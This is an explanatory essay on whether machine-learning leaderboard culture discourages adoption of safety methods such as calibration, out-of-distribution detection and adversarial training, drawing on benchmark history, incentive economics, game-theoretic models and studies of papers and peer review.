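# How leaderboard culture shapes which AI safety methods get adopted

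## What is leaderboard culture, and how could it affect safety methods?

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers call the resulting program a model, and for several decades they have compared models mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their benchmark scores. The number that determines the ranking is the headline metric, usually accuracy, which is the share of answers a model gets right. The best score reported so far on a benchmark is the state of the art, or SOTA.

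Leaderboard culture is the habit of treating a high place in such a ranking as the main evidence that the work is good. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) repeat a colleague's name for it, the "iron rule" of machine learning, under which the case for a new method rests largely on whether it beats the state of the art on a relevant benchmark.

Some methods make a model safer without raising its score. If recognition depends on rank, researchers have less reason to work on these methods and companies have less reason to use them. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications and concluded that competition often puts state-of-the-art performance ahead of broader societal concerns. They chose publications that criticise benchmarks, though, so their review is good evidence that many people worry about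 this, but not of how often it happens.

### How a leaderboard works: GLUE

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a typical case. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, collected nine tests of English comprehension. In one of them the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical; in others it decides whether a film review is favourable, or whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. A team runs its model on the test sentences and uploads the answers to a website for grading. For four of the datasets the correct answers are private, so a team cannot train on them. The site then takes a plain average:

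GLUE score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9

Each s is the score on one task. If a task has two metrics, the site averages them first. Only the overall average determines a model's rank. The site also shows results on a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 sentence pairs, which the GLUE team built by hand to test how models handle negation, quantifiers and other points of logic and grammar.

The top score on the GLUE leaderboard rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by late May 2019, according to *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), which put human performance at 87.1 based on non-expert crowdworkers who took the same tests. By early July, the best model had reached 88.4. On GLUE's diagnostic set, however, models scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019).

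The main GLUE score, which set the ranking, passed the human level within about a year, while the diagnostic score lagged far behind. Difficulty alone, rather than the leaderboard, could account for this gap, because the diagnostic examples target phenomena that are hard for language models. The GLUE team offered them as a tool for analysing errors and expressly not as a benchmark. Some unranked abilities also improved as a by-product of progress on the main score, such as the handling of double negation.

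### How shared tests became the norm

The practice goes back to handwriting recognition. Around 1960 each laboratory tested its own method on its own samples, so nobody could tell whose was best. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, put 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people onto punch cards, and Highleyman later mailed copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage. According to Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024), one published method had a reported accuracy of 78.4% but got only 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced it and ran it on their own data.

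Shared tests became an institution two decades later because of concerns about how research money was spent. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had given AI laboratories large grants with few conditions, and the results had disappointed. In 1969, John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had written of speech recognition: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." When DARPA returned to speech and language research in the mid-1980s, it wanted protection against such deceit. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) describes the design. Every team worked on the same defined task with shared data, a neutral agency (the US standards institute, NIST) scored the results with an objective metric, and the teams had to disclose their methods to the sponsor and to one another. This became known as the common task method.

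Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the scheme. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, name the programme manager Allen Sears, who proposed it in 1985, and say that his colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. Orr and Kang credit Wayne and give the date as 1986. In the first contest, a statistical speech recogniser from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won decisively. The metric was crude because it ignored a word's meaning and its importance in the sentence, but the contests settled the dispute between the two approaches after years of argument.

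The agency was soon no longer needed. In the late 1980s a graduate student, David Aha, set up the UCI machine learning repository, from which anyone could download datasets. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) dates the habit of treating a dataset as a benchmark from this period. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), language researchers had adopted shared tasks because no other kind of programme could have won American funding in the mid-1980s. By 2019, leaderboards were commonplace in speech, language and vision.

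In computer vision, the decisive contest was ImageNet. From 2010, teams trained models on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested them on new photographs. A model could name five categories per photograph, and its answer counted as an error only if none of the five was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports a winning error rate of 28.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012. The 2012 winner, a team from the University of Toronto, used a deep neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable numbers. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2%. A year later, the vast majority of entrants had switched to deep networks. By 2017 the winning error rate had fallen to 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

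GLUE brought the same format to general language understanding, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted barely longer before a model outscored people. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists a Microsoft model in first place with a score of 90.3, compared with 89.8 for people.

Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how much data a method needed. Koch and Peterson find that tables showing accuracy alone have largely replaced these plots. This is a precedent for the worry about safety, because data efficiency is also a virtue that a ranking by accuracy leaves out. But data also became far cheaper over those years, which would have made people care less about efficiency whatever the tables showed.

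There is also a strong case for benchmarks. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems concedes nearly every complaint about them and then points out that they worked. Models that rank higher on ImageNet also tend to rank higher on other image datasets, even though the scores do not carry over. The contests were therefore picking out better image classifiers, so the worry about safety methods has to concern what the scores don't measure. Still, *Position* (2026) complains that the field judges work by marginal leaderboard gains, and *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks developers highlight now serve market positioning more than measurement.

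### Three safety methods

Three methods make good test cases, because researchers have known about all of them for years and each guards against a different failure.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration guards against overconfidence, which can lead a doctor or another program to act on a wrong answer.

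Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data, so that the system can flag or refuse them. Without it, a classifier for skin conditions might confidently return a diagnosis for a photograph of a carpet.

Adversarial training means training a model on worst-case altered inputs so that it resists adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model err. For example, a person might adjust a few pixels of a banned image to get it past a filter.

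A team could win the ImageNet contest while neglecting all three of these failures. A model's error rate depended on which five categories it named for each photograph, regardless of how confident it was. Every test photograph belonged to one of the 1,000 categories, so a model never had reason to decline to answer, and nobody tampered with the photographs.

### What counts as adoption

Whether a method "caught on" depends on where one looks. Adoption here means use of a method, at four levels.

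| Level | A method counts as adopted when | What a count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | researchers apply it in their own experiments | use that nobody writes up |
| Software libraries | a widely used package includes it, above all as the default setting | whether anyone switches it on |
| Released models | a developer builds it into a model that others can use | methods the developer keeps quiet about |
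| Deployed systems | a product runs it on real users' inputs | most of what goes on inside companies |

Citations are the easiest thing to count, but they fit none of these levels well. A researcher may cite a method without using it, as background, as a rival to beat or as an example of what not to do. Citations also miss some real use, because an engineer who puts a method into a product usually publishes nothing. According to the Max Planck essay, more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, and that count leaves out the many test runs behind each paper and all the engineering work that used the data. Safety methods surely also get used in ways that no paper records, though nobody knows how much.

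A method can also top a leaderboard and never be used. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental firm, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Tens of thousands of teams competed on a public leaderboard, and the winners reached the target in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Their score brought them fame and the prize money, but Orr and Kang report that Netflix never put the result into service. Its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work, and by then the firm was streaming films and had better data than ratings.

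### The hypothesis, and what would count against it

The hypothesis is that leaderboard competition sorts safety methods by their effect on the headline metric. Methods that raise the metric would spread at all four levels. Methods that leave it unchanged would stay optional, so libraries would offer them and specialists would study them, but people working on something else would leave them switched off. Methods that lower it would stay in specialist research, meaning papers about the method itself or the failure it guards against. The supposed reason is that people have limited time and computing power and use both on work that earns recognition.

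Calibration and OOD detection belong in the middle group, since a developer can often add either one without changing any of the model's answers. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary, unattacked images, so the hypothesis predicts that only specialists will use it for image models. It should have been adopted more widely for the language tasks where it raises accuracy. Few comparisons come closer to a natural experiment, because the basic method is the same but its effect on the score is reversed, although images and text also differ in many other ways.

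Several findings would count against the hypothesis. One would be a method that doesn't change the score but still becomes the default in major libraries and released models, without a law or large customer requiring it. Another would be companies routinely shipping models with a protection that lowers accuracy. If adversarial training raised scores on language tasks and practitioners still ignored it, some other obstacle would be preventing its adoption. And if safety methods were adopted just as rarely in areas of machine learning that have no leaderboards, the leaderboards would probably be irrelevant.

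Finding the predicted pattern would not prove that leaderboards caused it. ImageNet in 2013 fits the first prediction, since nearly everyone adopted the method that had just won. But deep networks were also much better at recognising pictures, so anyone who wanted a good classifier would have switched without looking at a ranking. Similarly, a buyer who has never heard of a leaderboard may refuse a product if a safety method makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. The middle group is therefore more informative. Calibration need not reduce accuracy, so if developers leave it out, a trade-off against accuracy cannot be the reason. The remaining possible reasons are incentives, effort, computing cost and lack of demand.

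## Why would ranking by one number discourage methods that do not raise it?

The core of the argument comes from economics, where the usual example is a schoolteacher. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers will probably work harder at what the test covers and may neglect what it doesn't, such as curiosity, creative thinking and clear speech. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a model that predicts when this will happen.

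### When only one of two tasks earns a reward

A worker divides effort between two tasks and bears the burden of that effort. The employer can measure only one task, and imperfectly, so the wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus α for each unit of measured output. The worker adds effort to each task until the burden of one more unit equals what it brings in. How the bonus affects the unmeasured task depends on whether work on one task makes the other harder or easier.

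A small case with numbers shows the effect. Suppose a research team splits its effort between accuracy (a) and safety (s). It cares about both for their own sake, at 6 per unit of effort, and it also receives the bonus α for accuracy. Effort becomes more tiring as it grows, and work on either task makes the other more tiring too:

payoff = (6 + α)a + 6s − ½a² − ½s² − ½as

The team does best when an extra unit of effort on either task would bring no net gain:

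6 + α = a + ½s

6 = s + ½a

The solution is a = 4 + (4/3)α and s = 4 − (2/3)α. Without a bonus, the team puts 4 units into each task. With a bonus of 3, it puts 8 units into accuracy and 2 into safety. With a bonus of 6, it puts 12 into accuracy and none into safety, even though it values safety as much as before and works harder overall.

The result reverses if the tasks help each other. If the last term is +½as and the team's own interest in each task is 2, the team again produces 4 units of each without a bonus. With an accuracy bonus of 6, it produces 12 units of accuracy and 8 of safety. Rewarding accuracy therefore harms safety only if the two compete for something, such as time, computing power or the model's own capacity.

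Two tasks compete most for a worker's time when every hour spent on one is an hour lost to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The builder is happy to work a certain number of hours for fixed pay and has no preference about how to divide them between tasks. Any bonus for speed, however small, will lead the builder to spend all those hours on speed. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract has no bonus.

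Another remedy in their paper is to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. In machine learning, specialist safety researchers would do the unmeasured tasks, and nobody would rank them by accuracy. This would keep safety research going, but it would not give anyone else a reason to use the results.

Recognition in machine learning comes from reviewers, hiring committees, customers and investors, rather than from a single employer who sets a bonus. How much reviewers reward headline scores is an empirical question. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes funders as moving capital towards high scorers, but also as considering market adoption, media sentiment and past incidents.

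Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the multitask model to benchmarks directly. The weights that a benchmark gives to its test items take the place of the bonus, and the laboratory directs its effort accordingly. An item with zero weight changes only through spillover from work on the others. If safety is such an item, it improves when the work that raises accuracy also makes the model safer, stays put when the two are unrelated, and gets worse when they conflict. (A scoring rule that penalises "I don't know" is harsher still, because it gives abstention a negative weight.)

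Haupt and colleagues also calculate the weight that a well-meaning designer should choose. For a single item it is

v = xw / (x + rσ²)

Here w is the item's value to society, x is how readily effort improves it, σ² is the noise in its measurement and r is the laboratory's dislike of risk. If rσ² equals x, the best weight is half of w. So even a designer who cares about safety should weight a noisy safety measure below its full social value, because laboratories are wary of investing in a score that moves by chance. Haupt and colleagues test their approach with values drawn from workers' preferences about automation, and note that these values leave out safety effects on other people.

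### Three safety methods on one leaderboard

On a leaderboard, recognition depends on rank, so the value of a point depends on how close the rivals are. Imagine twenty teams spaced 0.3 points apart, with the leader at 91.2% accuracy. The fifth-place team, at 90.0%, is considering three safety methods, which would change its accuracy by +0.5, 0 and −2 points. Each would take five weeks to build and test. All the rivals spend those five weeks on ordinary tuning (small adjustments to the existing model), which gains 0.1 points a week.

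| What the team does | Final accuracy | Rank if rivals stood still | Rank after rivals gain 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the method worth +0.5 | 90.5% | 4th | 5th |
| Adds the neutral method | 90.0% | 5th | 6th |
| Adds the method that costs 2 points | 88.0% | 11th | 13th |
| Tunes for five weeks | 90.5% | 4th | 5th |

The neutral method doesn't change the team's accuracy, but the team still drops one place because the sixth-placed team has risen from 89.7% to 90.2%. The method that adds 0.5 percentage points raises accuracy as much as tuning does, so the team can have the extra safety without ranking lower than it would with tuning.

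The neutral method hurts the team's score only because it takes time away from tuning. If it took half a day, the team would lose about 0.01 points of tuning gains and keep its place. If teams also skip real neutral methods that are quick to apply, lost time cannot be the reason, though the lack of any reward still could be.

The gaps between scores also matter. If rivals were 3 points apart, even the method that lowers the score by 2 points would not change the team's rank. A team could also enter its most accurate model on the leaderboard, then add the safety method to the version it releases. The ranking would then affect what researchers publish more than what users get.

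### Rank and usefulness

In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) use the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good, to analyse how a high-ranking model differs from a useful one. They treat the leaderboard as a consumer of models, which they admit is unorthodox.

The leaderboard's utility depends only on rank, so a gain in accuracy adds nothing unless the model overtakes a rival. In the example above, a gain of 0.2 points would be worth nothing if rivals' scores stayed the same, because the next team is 0.3 points ahead. For people who put models to work, any gain in accuracy has some value. They also care about a model's size, speed, energy use, fairness, resistance to adversarial examples and performance on unfamiliar data, none of which affects a typical ranking. A hospital willing to give up three points of accuracy for protection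 from confident mistakes would choose the method that lowers accuracy by two, but the team that offered it would fall to thirteenth place.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give an example in which a simple word-counting model scores 78%, an older neural network 81% and the best large model 92%. Many practitioners might be happy with a small, fast model that scores 85%, but building one would not get a researcher to the top of the ranking.

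People built small models even though the rankings gave no credit for size or speed. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky report that it retains 97% of BERT's language understanding. It saves its users money, so there was demand for it. This limits the argument, because a property can do well without a leaderboard if somebody is willing to pay for it. Safety methods are in a weaker position when the people they protect don't choose the model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's paper is an opinion piece and does not estimate anyone's utility, so it does not show how large the gap between rankings and utility usually is.

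### From one team to a whole field

If many researchers face the same incentive, the field may narrow. Koch and Peterson argue that this happened, drawing on 45 interviews and 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods had similar accuracy but different strengths; decision trees, for example, were easy to explain. Accuracy mattered most even then, but peer reviewers and theorists also gave credit for other qualities, such as simplicity and needing little data.

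After the 2012 ImageNet contest, publications on deep learning rose sharply while publications on other families of methods stayed level, so the other families' share of a growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to career incentives. When a contribution counts only if it beats the state of the art, the safest plan is to start from the current best model and improve it slightly. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep networks are so opaque that they are hard to judge by anything except their scores, which made the field rely more on benchmarks.

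Koch and Peterson do not attribute this to benchmarks alone, since graphics chips, very large datasets and money from technology companies arrived in the same years and favoured the same methods. They also credit the narrow focus with the field's exceptionally fast progress. They did not count safety methods. Calibration, OOD detection and adversarial training all work on deep networks, so the shift to deep learning did not by itself exclude them. Only the broader argument, that researchers stopped getting credit for anything but accuracy, applies to these methods.

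### When rivals respond to each other

The worked example assumed that rivals tune steadily whatever the team does. Real rivals would react, and two game-theoretic papers from 2026 model these reactions.

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) describes a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others then respond. The benchmark designer first chooses a testing procedure, and the developers then decide how much effort to spend on training aimed at that test. Each model has a fixed underlying quality, which the developers know and the designer does not. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its effort.

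They make four main assumptions:

- Each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last.
- With equal effort, a better model scores higher.
- Extra effort brings diminishing returns.
- A weaker model does not find it easier to catch up at higher scores.

In a Nash equilibrium, no developer would gain by changing its own effort alone. Chen and colleagues prove that in any such equilibrium nobody trains for the test and the ranking matches true quality, as long as ties go to the better model. They consider only developers who pick a definite level of effort, not ones who randomise. But no such equilibrium exists if, anywhere on the leaderboard, the extra reward for the next place up outweighs the effort of overtaking the model there. One developer would overtake, its rival would respond, and the race would never settle. In the worked example, the team in fifth place needs just over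 three weeks of tuning to overtake a rival that stands still, so it will try if moving up to fourth is worth more to it than that work. Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks have this problem, although the proof depends on the size of the rewards, which they did not measure.

Their remedy is tune-before-test, in which the designer gives every model the same extra training on the task before scoring it. They tried this with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of common-sense language understanding. Without the extra training, a developer could change the ranking with 18 more training steps. After every model had received 3,000 steps, a developer would need at least 384,668 more, a figure they extrapolated from fitted curves.

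The account of the race also applies to safety. When a little effort can raise a model's rank, developers have a reason to spend time on the score that they could have spent elsewhere. But the reassuring result about true quality does not extend to safety. Chen and colleagues note that quality can have several dimensions, but the benchmark's weights combine them into a single number, and a safety property with zero weight has no effect on it. A ranking can therefore be stable and correct in their sense with an unsafe model in first place. Tune-before-test would reduce the disadvantage of using the neutral method, because five weeks of tuning would no longer raise a model's rank. It would not help the method that lowers the score by 2 points if that loss remained after the extra training.

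In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) assume that each developer can invest in several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. Each tries to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible, weighted by capability, at the lowest cost. Two developers that are equally good at turning investment into each capability can end up with the same strengths. But if there are two capabilities and each developer is four times as productive as the other in a different one, each may invest only in the one it is better at. So a shared ranking does not necessarily make all models alike.

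Raman and colleagues compared these predictions with data from LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. For each additional 10 rating points a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next release gained about 4.8 more points in that category. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and that between the first and fiftieth by 66%. Some developers still kept their particular strengths throughout. Raman and colleagues say these patterns do not show that the rankings caused the convergence.

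Their result on catching up assumes that every capability has a positive weight. It does not apply to a safety property that nobody scores, because a developer that lags on it loses no comparisons. None of the eight categories they analysed is a safety property. Specialisation could extend to safety, since a developer that is especially good at it might concentrate on it, but only if customers or evaluators gave it some weight.

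The two papers also differ on how much a small loss of accuracy matters. In Raman and colleagues' model, a slightly worse model wins slightly fewer comparisons. If rewards depend on rank, as Chen and colleagues assume, the same loss can drop a model several places, and the drop gets larger as the leading models get closer in accuracy.

### Do developers chase rank in practice?

There is good evidence that some companies try to raise their leaderboard scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million Chatbot Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site let selected companies test privately and publish only their best score. If the 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, following a bell curve, the best score would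 be about two standard deviations too high on average.

Companies also receive Arena data from the comparisons in which their models appear. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena leaderboard.

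Companies can test models privately for ordinary reasons, such as choosing between product designs, so some of the 27 versions may not have been attempts to climb the ranking. The study supports the claim that developers put effort into rank. But it has no data on how these companies divide their staff and computing power, so it can't show whether any of that effort took resources away from safety.

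## Do machine learning papers and reviewers reward headline scores?

The argument from incentives depends on high scores bringing recognition. Researchers get much of that recognition by publishing at a few large conferences, where other researchers review the submissions. The complaint that these conferences reward scores can mean any of three claims. There is good evidence that researchers justify their papers by performance, mixed evidence that they measure little else, and thin evidence that reviewers accept papers because of their higher scores. The third claim matters most here because researchers gain recognition by having their papers accepted.

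### How papers justify themselves

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They deliberately chose highly cited papers rather than a random sample. Authors write conference papers to persuade reviewers, so the text shows what they think reviewers value. Highly cited papers also become models for others.

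The team read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every property that a sentence presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work and added new values as they found them. They coded ten papers together until everyone agreed, then coded the full set, with two readers for 40% of the papers. Paired readers agreed 87% of the time on which values were present, but much of that could be chance, since most values are absent from most sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was a moderate 0.45. They agreed much better on which values were most common overall.

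Performance appeared in 96 of the 100 papers. A 2021 preprint of the study gave 87%, a figure that *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) and others have repeated. Generalisation, meaning that a method works on varied data or tasks, appeared in 89 papers, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any societal need that the work might serve. Two mentioned that the work could do harm, one in passing and the other with some discussion.

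Even when authors valued efficiency, they were often still focused on scores. They valued low resource use in only 15% of the papers that mentioned efficiency as a value. More often, they praised an efficient method because it would let them use larger models or more data.

These figures are strong evidence that influential papers appeal to performance, but weaker evidence that the headline metric crowds out safety, because Birhane and colleagues used "performance" broadly. One sentence they coded as performance reports high robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has changed. A paper about resisting attacks can therefore count as valuing performance. The study also had no comparison group of rarely cited papers. If those appeal to performance just as often, the appeal can't explain why some papers became influential. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific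 Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) looked for such values in a wider range of computer science but left their link with citations to future work.

The 98% figure counts papers that don't discuss the possible harms of their own work. It doesn't measure how many ignore safety methods. A paper that introduces a better way to calibrate models may never mention misuse, while a paper on face recognition could discuss surveillance at length and still present a badly overconfident model.

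### What papers and benchmarks measure

Authors might stress performance in the introduction and still test other things. In *Square One Bias in NLP*, Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) classified the 461 papers presented as talks at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). For each paper, they recorded which languages and metrics it used in its tests and whether it contributed to any of four areas besides accuracy: efficiency, coverage of several languages, interpretability (how well people can understand a model's workings), and fairness.

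The papers contributed most often to efficiency (17.8%), followed by multiple languages (13.9%), interpretability (11.7%) and fairness (6.3%). About 261 papers (56.6%) contributed to none of these four areas, 37.3% to exactly one, and 6.1% to more than one. In 38.8% of the papers, the only metrics were accuracy and F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.

Ruder and colleagues conclude that researchers do depart from the standard experiment, but usually in only one way at a time. Work on fairness tends to use only English, for example, and work in several languages tends to ignore fairness. They wondered whether specialists would combine areas more often, since a second area might help a paper stand out where everyone already studies the first. Specialists don't seem to do so, as only one of the ten papers they checked from an interpretability workshop also dealt with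 another of the four areas.

The hypothesis predicts this sort of division for safety methods, with specialists studying a property and everyone else leaving it out. Ordinary division of labour would also produce it, because a paper has limited space and each extra dimension requires more experiments.

But the study did not count safety methods. Its four areas do not include calibration, OOD detection or resistance to attack, so a paper devoted entirely to calibration could be one of the 261. Most papers ignored the four areas, but it is a guess that they also ignored safety.

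The share of papers using only accuracy or F1 can understate how many rely on a single headline metric, because it leaves out papers that report only BLEU. BLEU, the headline metric in machine translation, compares a system's output with human translations. The share was 91.7% in information extraction and 15.5% in the track for machine translation and multilingual work, but the lower figure doesn't mean that translation researchers evaluate their systems more broadly.

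Benchmarks are narrower than papers. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) covers 32,209 results from 3,867 papers on 2,298 benchmark datasets. The data came from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results into leaderboards. The same metric often appeared under many names (F1 alone had 63), so the researchers first merged 812 names into 187 distinct metrics.

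They found that 77.2% of the benchmarks, or about 1,770, reported a single metric. Another 14.4% reported two and 6% reported three, and no benchmark had more than six. If variants of the same metric count separately, the share with a single metric falls to 70.4%. Accuracy was by far the most common metric, appearing on 38% of benchmarks, and it was the only metric on 83.1% of those.

A small example shows what accuracy leaves out. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. One states 80% confidence in every answer and the other states 99%. Their accuracy is the same, but the second is badly overconfident. The Brier score, which Blagec and colleagues mention as an alternative to accuracy, picks up the difference:

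Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the model's stated probability that its answer is right, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The first model scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The second scores 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.99² ≈ 0.196. The models tie on accuracy, but a leaderboard that used this score would rank the better calibrated one first. Blagec and colleagues found that benchmarks rarely use the alternatives that critics of accuracy have proposed.

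Their data describe leaderboards better than they describe papers, because people entered results on the website by hand and may have left out some of what a paper reported, such as a table on calibration. Leaderboards clearly measure little besides the headline metric. The evidence on papers is patchier, and neither study counted how many papers test a safety property.

### Whether reviewers prefer higher scores

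If reviewers reward high scores, a submission that beats the state of the art should be more likely to be accepted than an equally sound, original and well-written one that does not. There appears to be no published estimate of how much more likely.

Measuring whether reviewers reward headline scores would be hard but possible. A researcher would need both rejected and accepted submissions, a record of how far each beat or missed the best earlier result, and some independent judgement of quality. A cleaner method would be an experiment in which organisers gave different reviewers copies of the same paper with only the results table changed.

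ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, publishes its reviews online, including those of many rejected papers. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) analyzed 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, of which 38.9% were accepted. The acceptance rate was 44.0% for papers that came with code, data or other supporting material and 32.5% for those without. Among borderline papers, quick and detailed replies to reviewers were associated with acceptance. Borderline papers whose reviews were mostly positive in tone were accepted 35.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those whose reviews were mostly negative.

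Jung and colleagues did not measure whether a method beat earlier results, or by how much. Their closest measure is the number of tables in a paper. Papers with more tables received higher ratings for their contribution and for the novelty of their experiments, but not for technical novelty. However, a table can show that a method did better or worse than earlier ones, and they did not analyse the numbers in the tables. They describe experimental results as one of the main things that reviewers consider, but did not test this.

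The gap also makes their other findings harder to interpret. Authors with impressive results may be more willing to release their code and find it easier to answer criticism. If so, part of the apparent reward for openness and good replies is a reward for results. Jung and colleagues stress that their findings are correlations.

Other research on ICLR has mostly asked about authors and procedure. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) found that experienced authors, longer papers and papers with more revisions had a better chance of acceptance in 2022. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) describes earlier work that found a strong bias between institutions, even after adjusting for paper quality. Acceptance therefore depends on much besides the score, but these results don't show whether reviewers reward headline scores.

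### How often accepted papers claim the top score

Accepted papers give a rough idea of how common such claims are. *Position*, YongKyung Oh's 2026 paper criticizing marginal leaderboard gains, includes a search of abstracts at six conferences for "state of the art" and its variants.

| Conference | Accepted abstracts with the phrase, 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 53% | 41% |
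| AAAI (AI in general) | 37% | 36% |
| ACL (language) | 33% | 20% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 29% | 24% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 25% | 28% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 22% | 23% |

At the three machine learning conferences, roughly three quarters of accepted papers did not use the phrase in the abstract, so a paper can be accepted without advertising a record there. The search misses claims worded differently, such as "achieves the best performance". The phrase's decline at CVPR and ACL might mean that records matter less at those conferences than they used to, or only that the phrase is becoming less popular.

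The percentages can't show whether claiming the state of the art improves a paper's chance of acceptance, because they leave out rejected papers. Suppose a conference accepts 2,500 of 10,000 submissions, and 1,025 of the accepted papers (41%) claim the state of the art. If 3,000 submissions made that claim, 34% of them were accepted, compared with 21% of the rest. If 5,000 made it, 20.5% of them were accepted, compared with 29.5% of the rest.

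### What conferences tell their reviewers

Conference organisers evidently believe that some reviewers overvalue benchmark scores. ACL's *Reviewing Advice* (2021) told reviewers not to reject papers just for falling short of the state of the art, or accept them just for beating it. It explained that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low ratings to any system that failed to set a record.

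ACL Rolling Review, the shared submission system for the main language-processing conferences, has a similar rule. Its guidelines list complaining that results do not surpass the latest state of the art (SOTA) as a common fault in reviews. They explain that "SOTA results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution", and that a paper may improve efficiency, interpretability or fairness instead. The lack of a record score is not a weakness if the authors never claimed one. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report common problems with their reviews, and the person overseeing the paper takes the reports into account.

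A rule against a practice is some evidence that the practice exists, but it doesn't show how common the practice is or whether reviewers follow the rule. These rules also apply only to language research, while the conference with the highest share of record claims in Oh's count is CVPR, a vision conference.

Authors' complaints give a slightly better idea of how common this is. In ACL's *Peer Review Report* (2023), the problem authors reported most often was reviewers dismissing papers with shortcuts such as "too simple" or "not SOTA". *LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that these shortcuts made up 24.3% of all the issues authors reported that year. However, that figure covers more than a dozen shortcuts, which the report does not separate. It also comes from authors, who may blame a rejection on the reviewer's laziness.

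Purkayastha and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, search 684 reviews from 2022 for passages that might be lazy criticism. Two doctoral students with reviewing experience then sorted 500 passages into categories, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. The most common fault was asking for extra experiments without saying why the paper needed them, followed by unsupported complaints that the work was not novel enough, and complaints about the English. The "Not SOTA" (not state of the art) category was not among the three most common.

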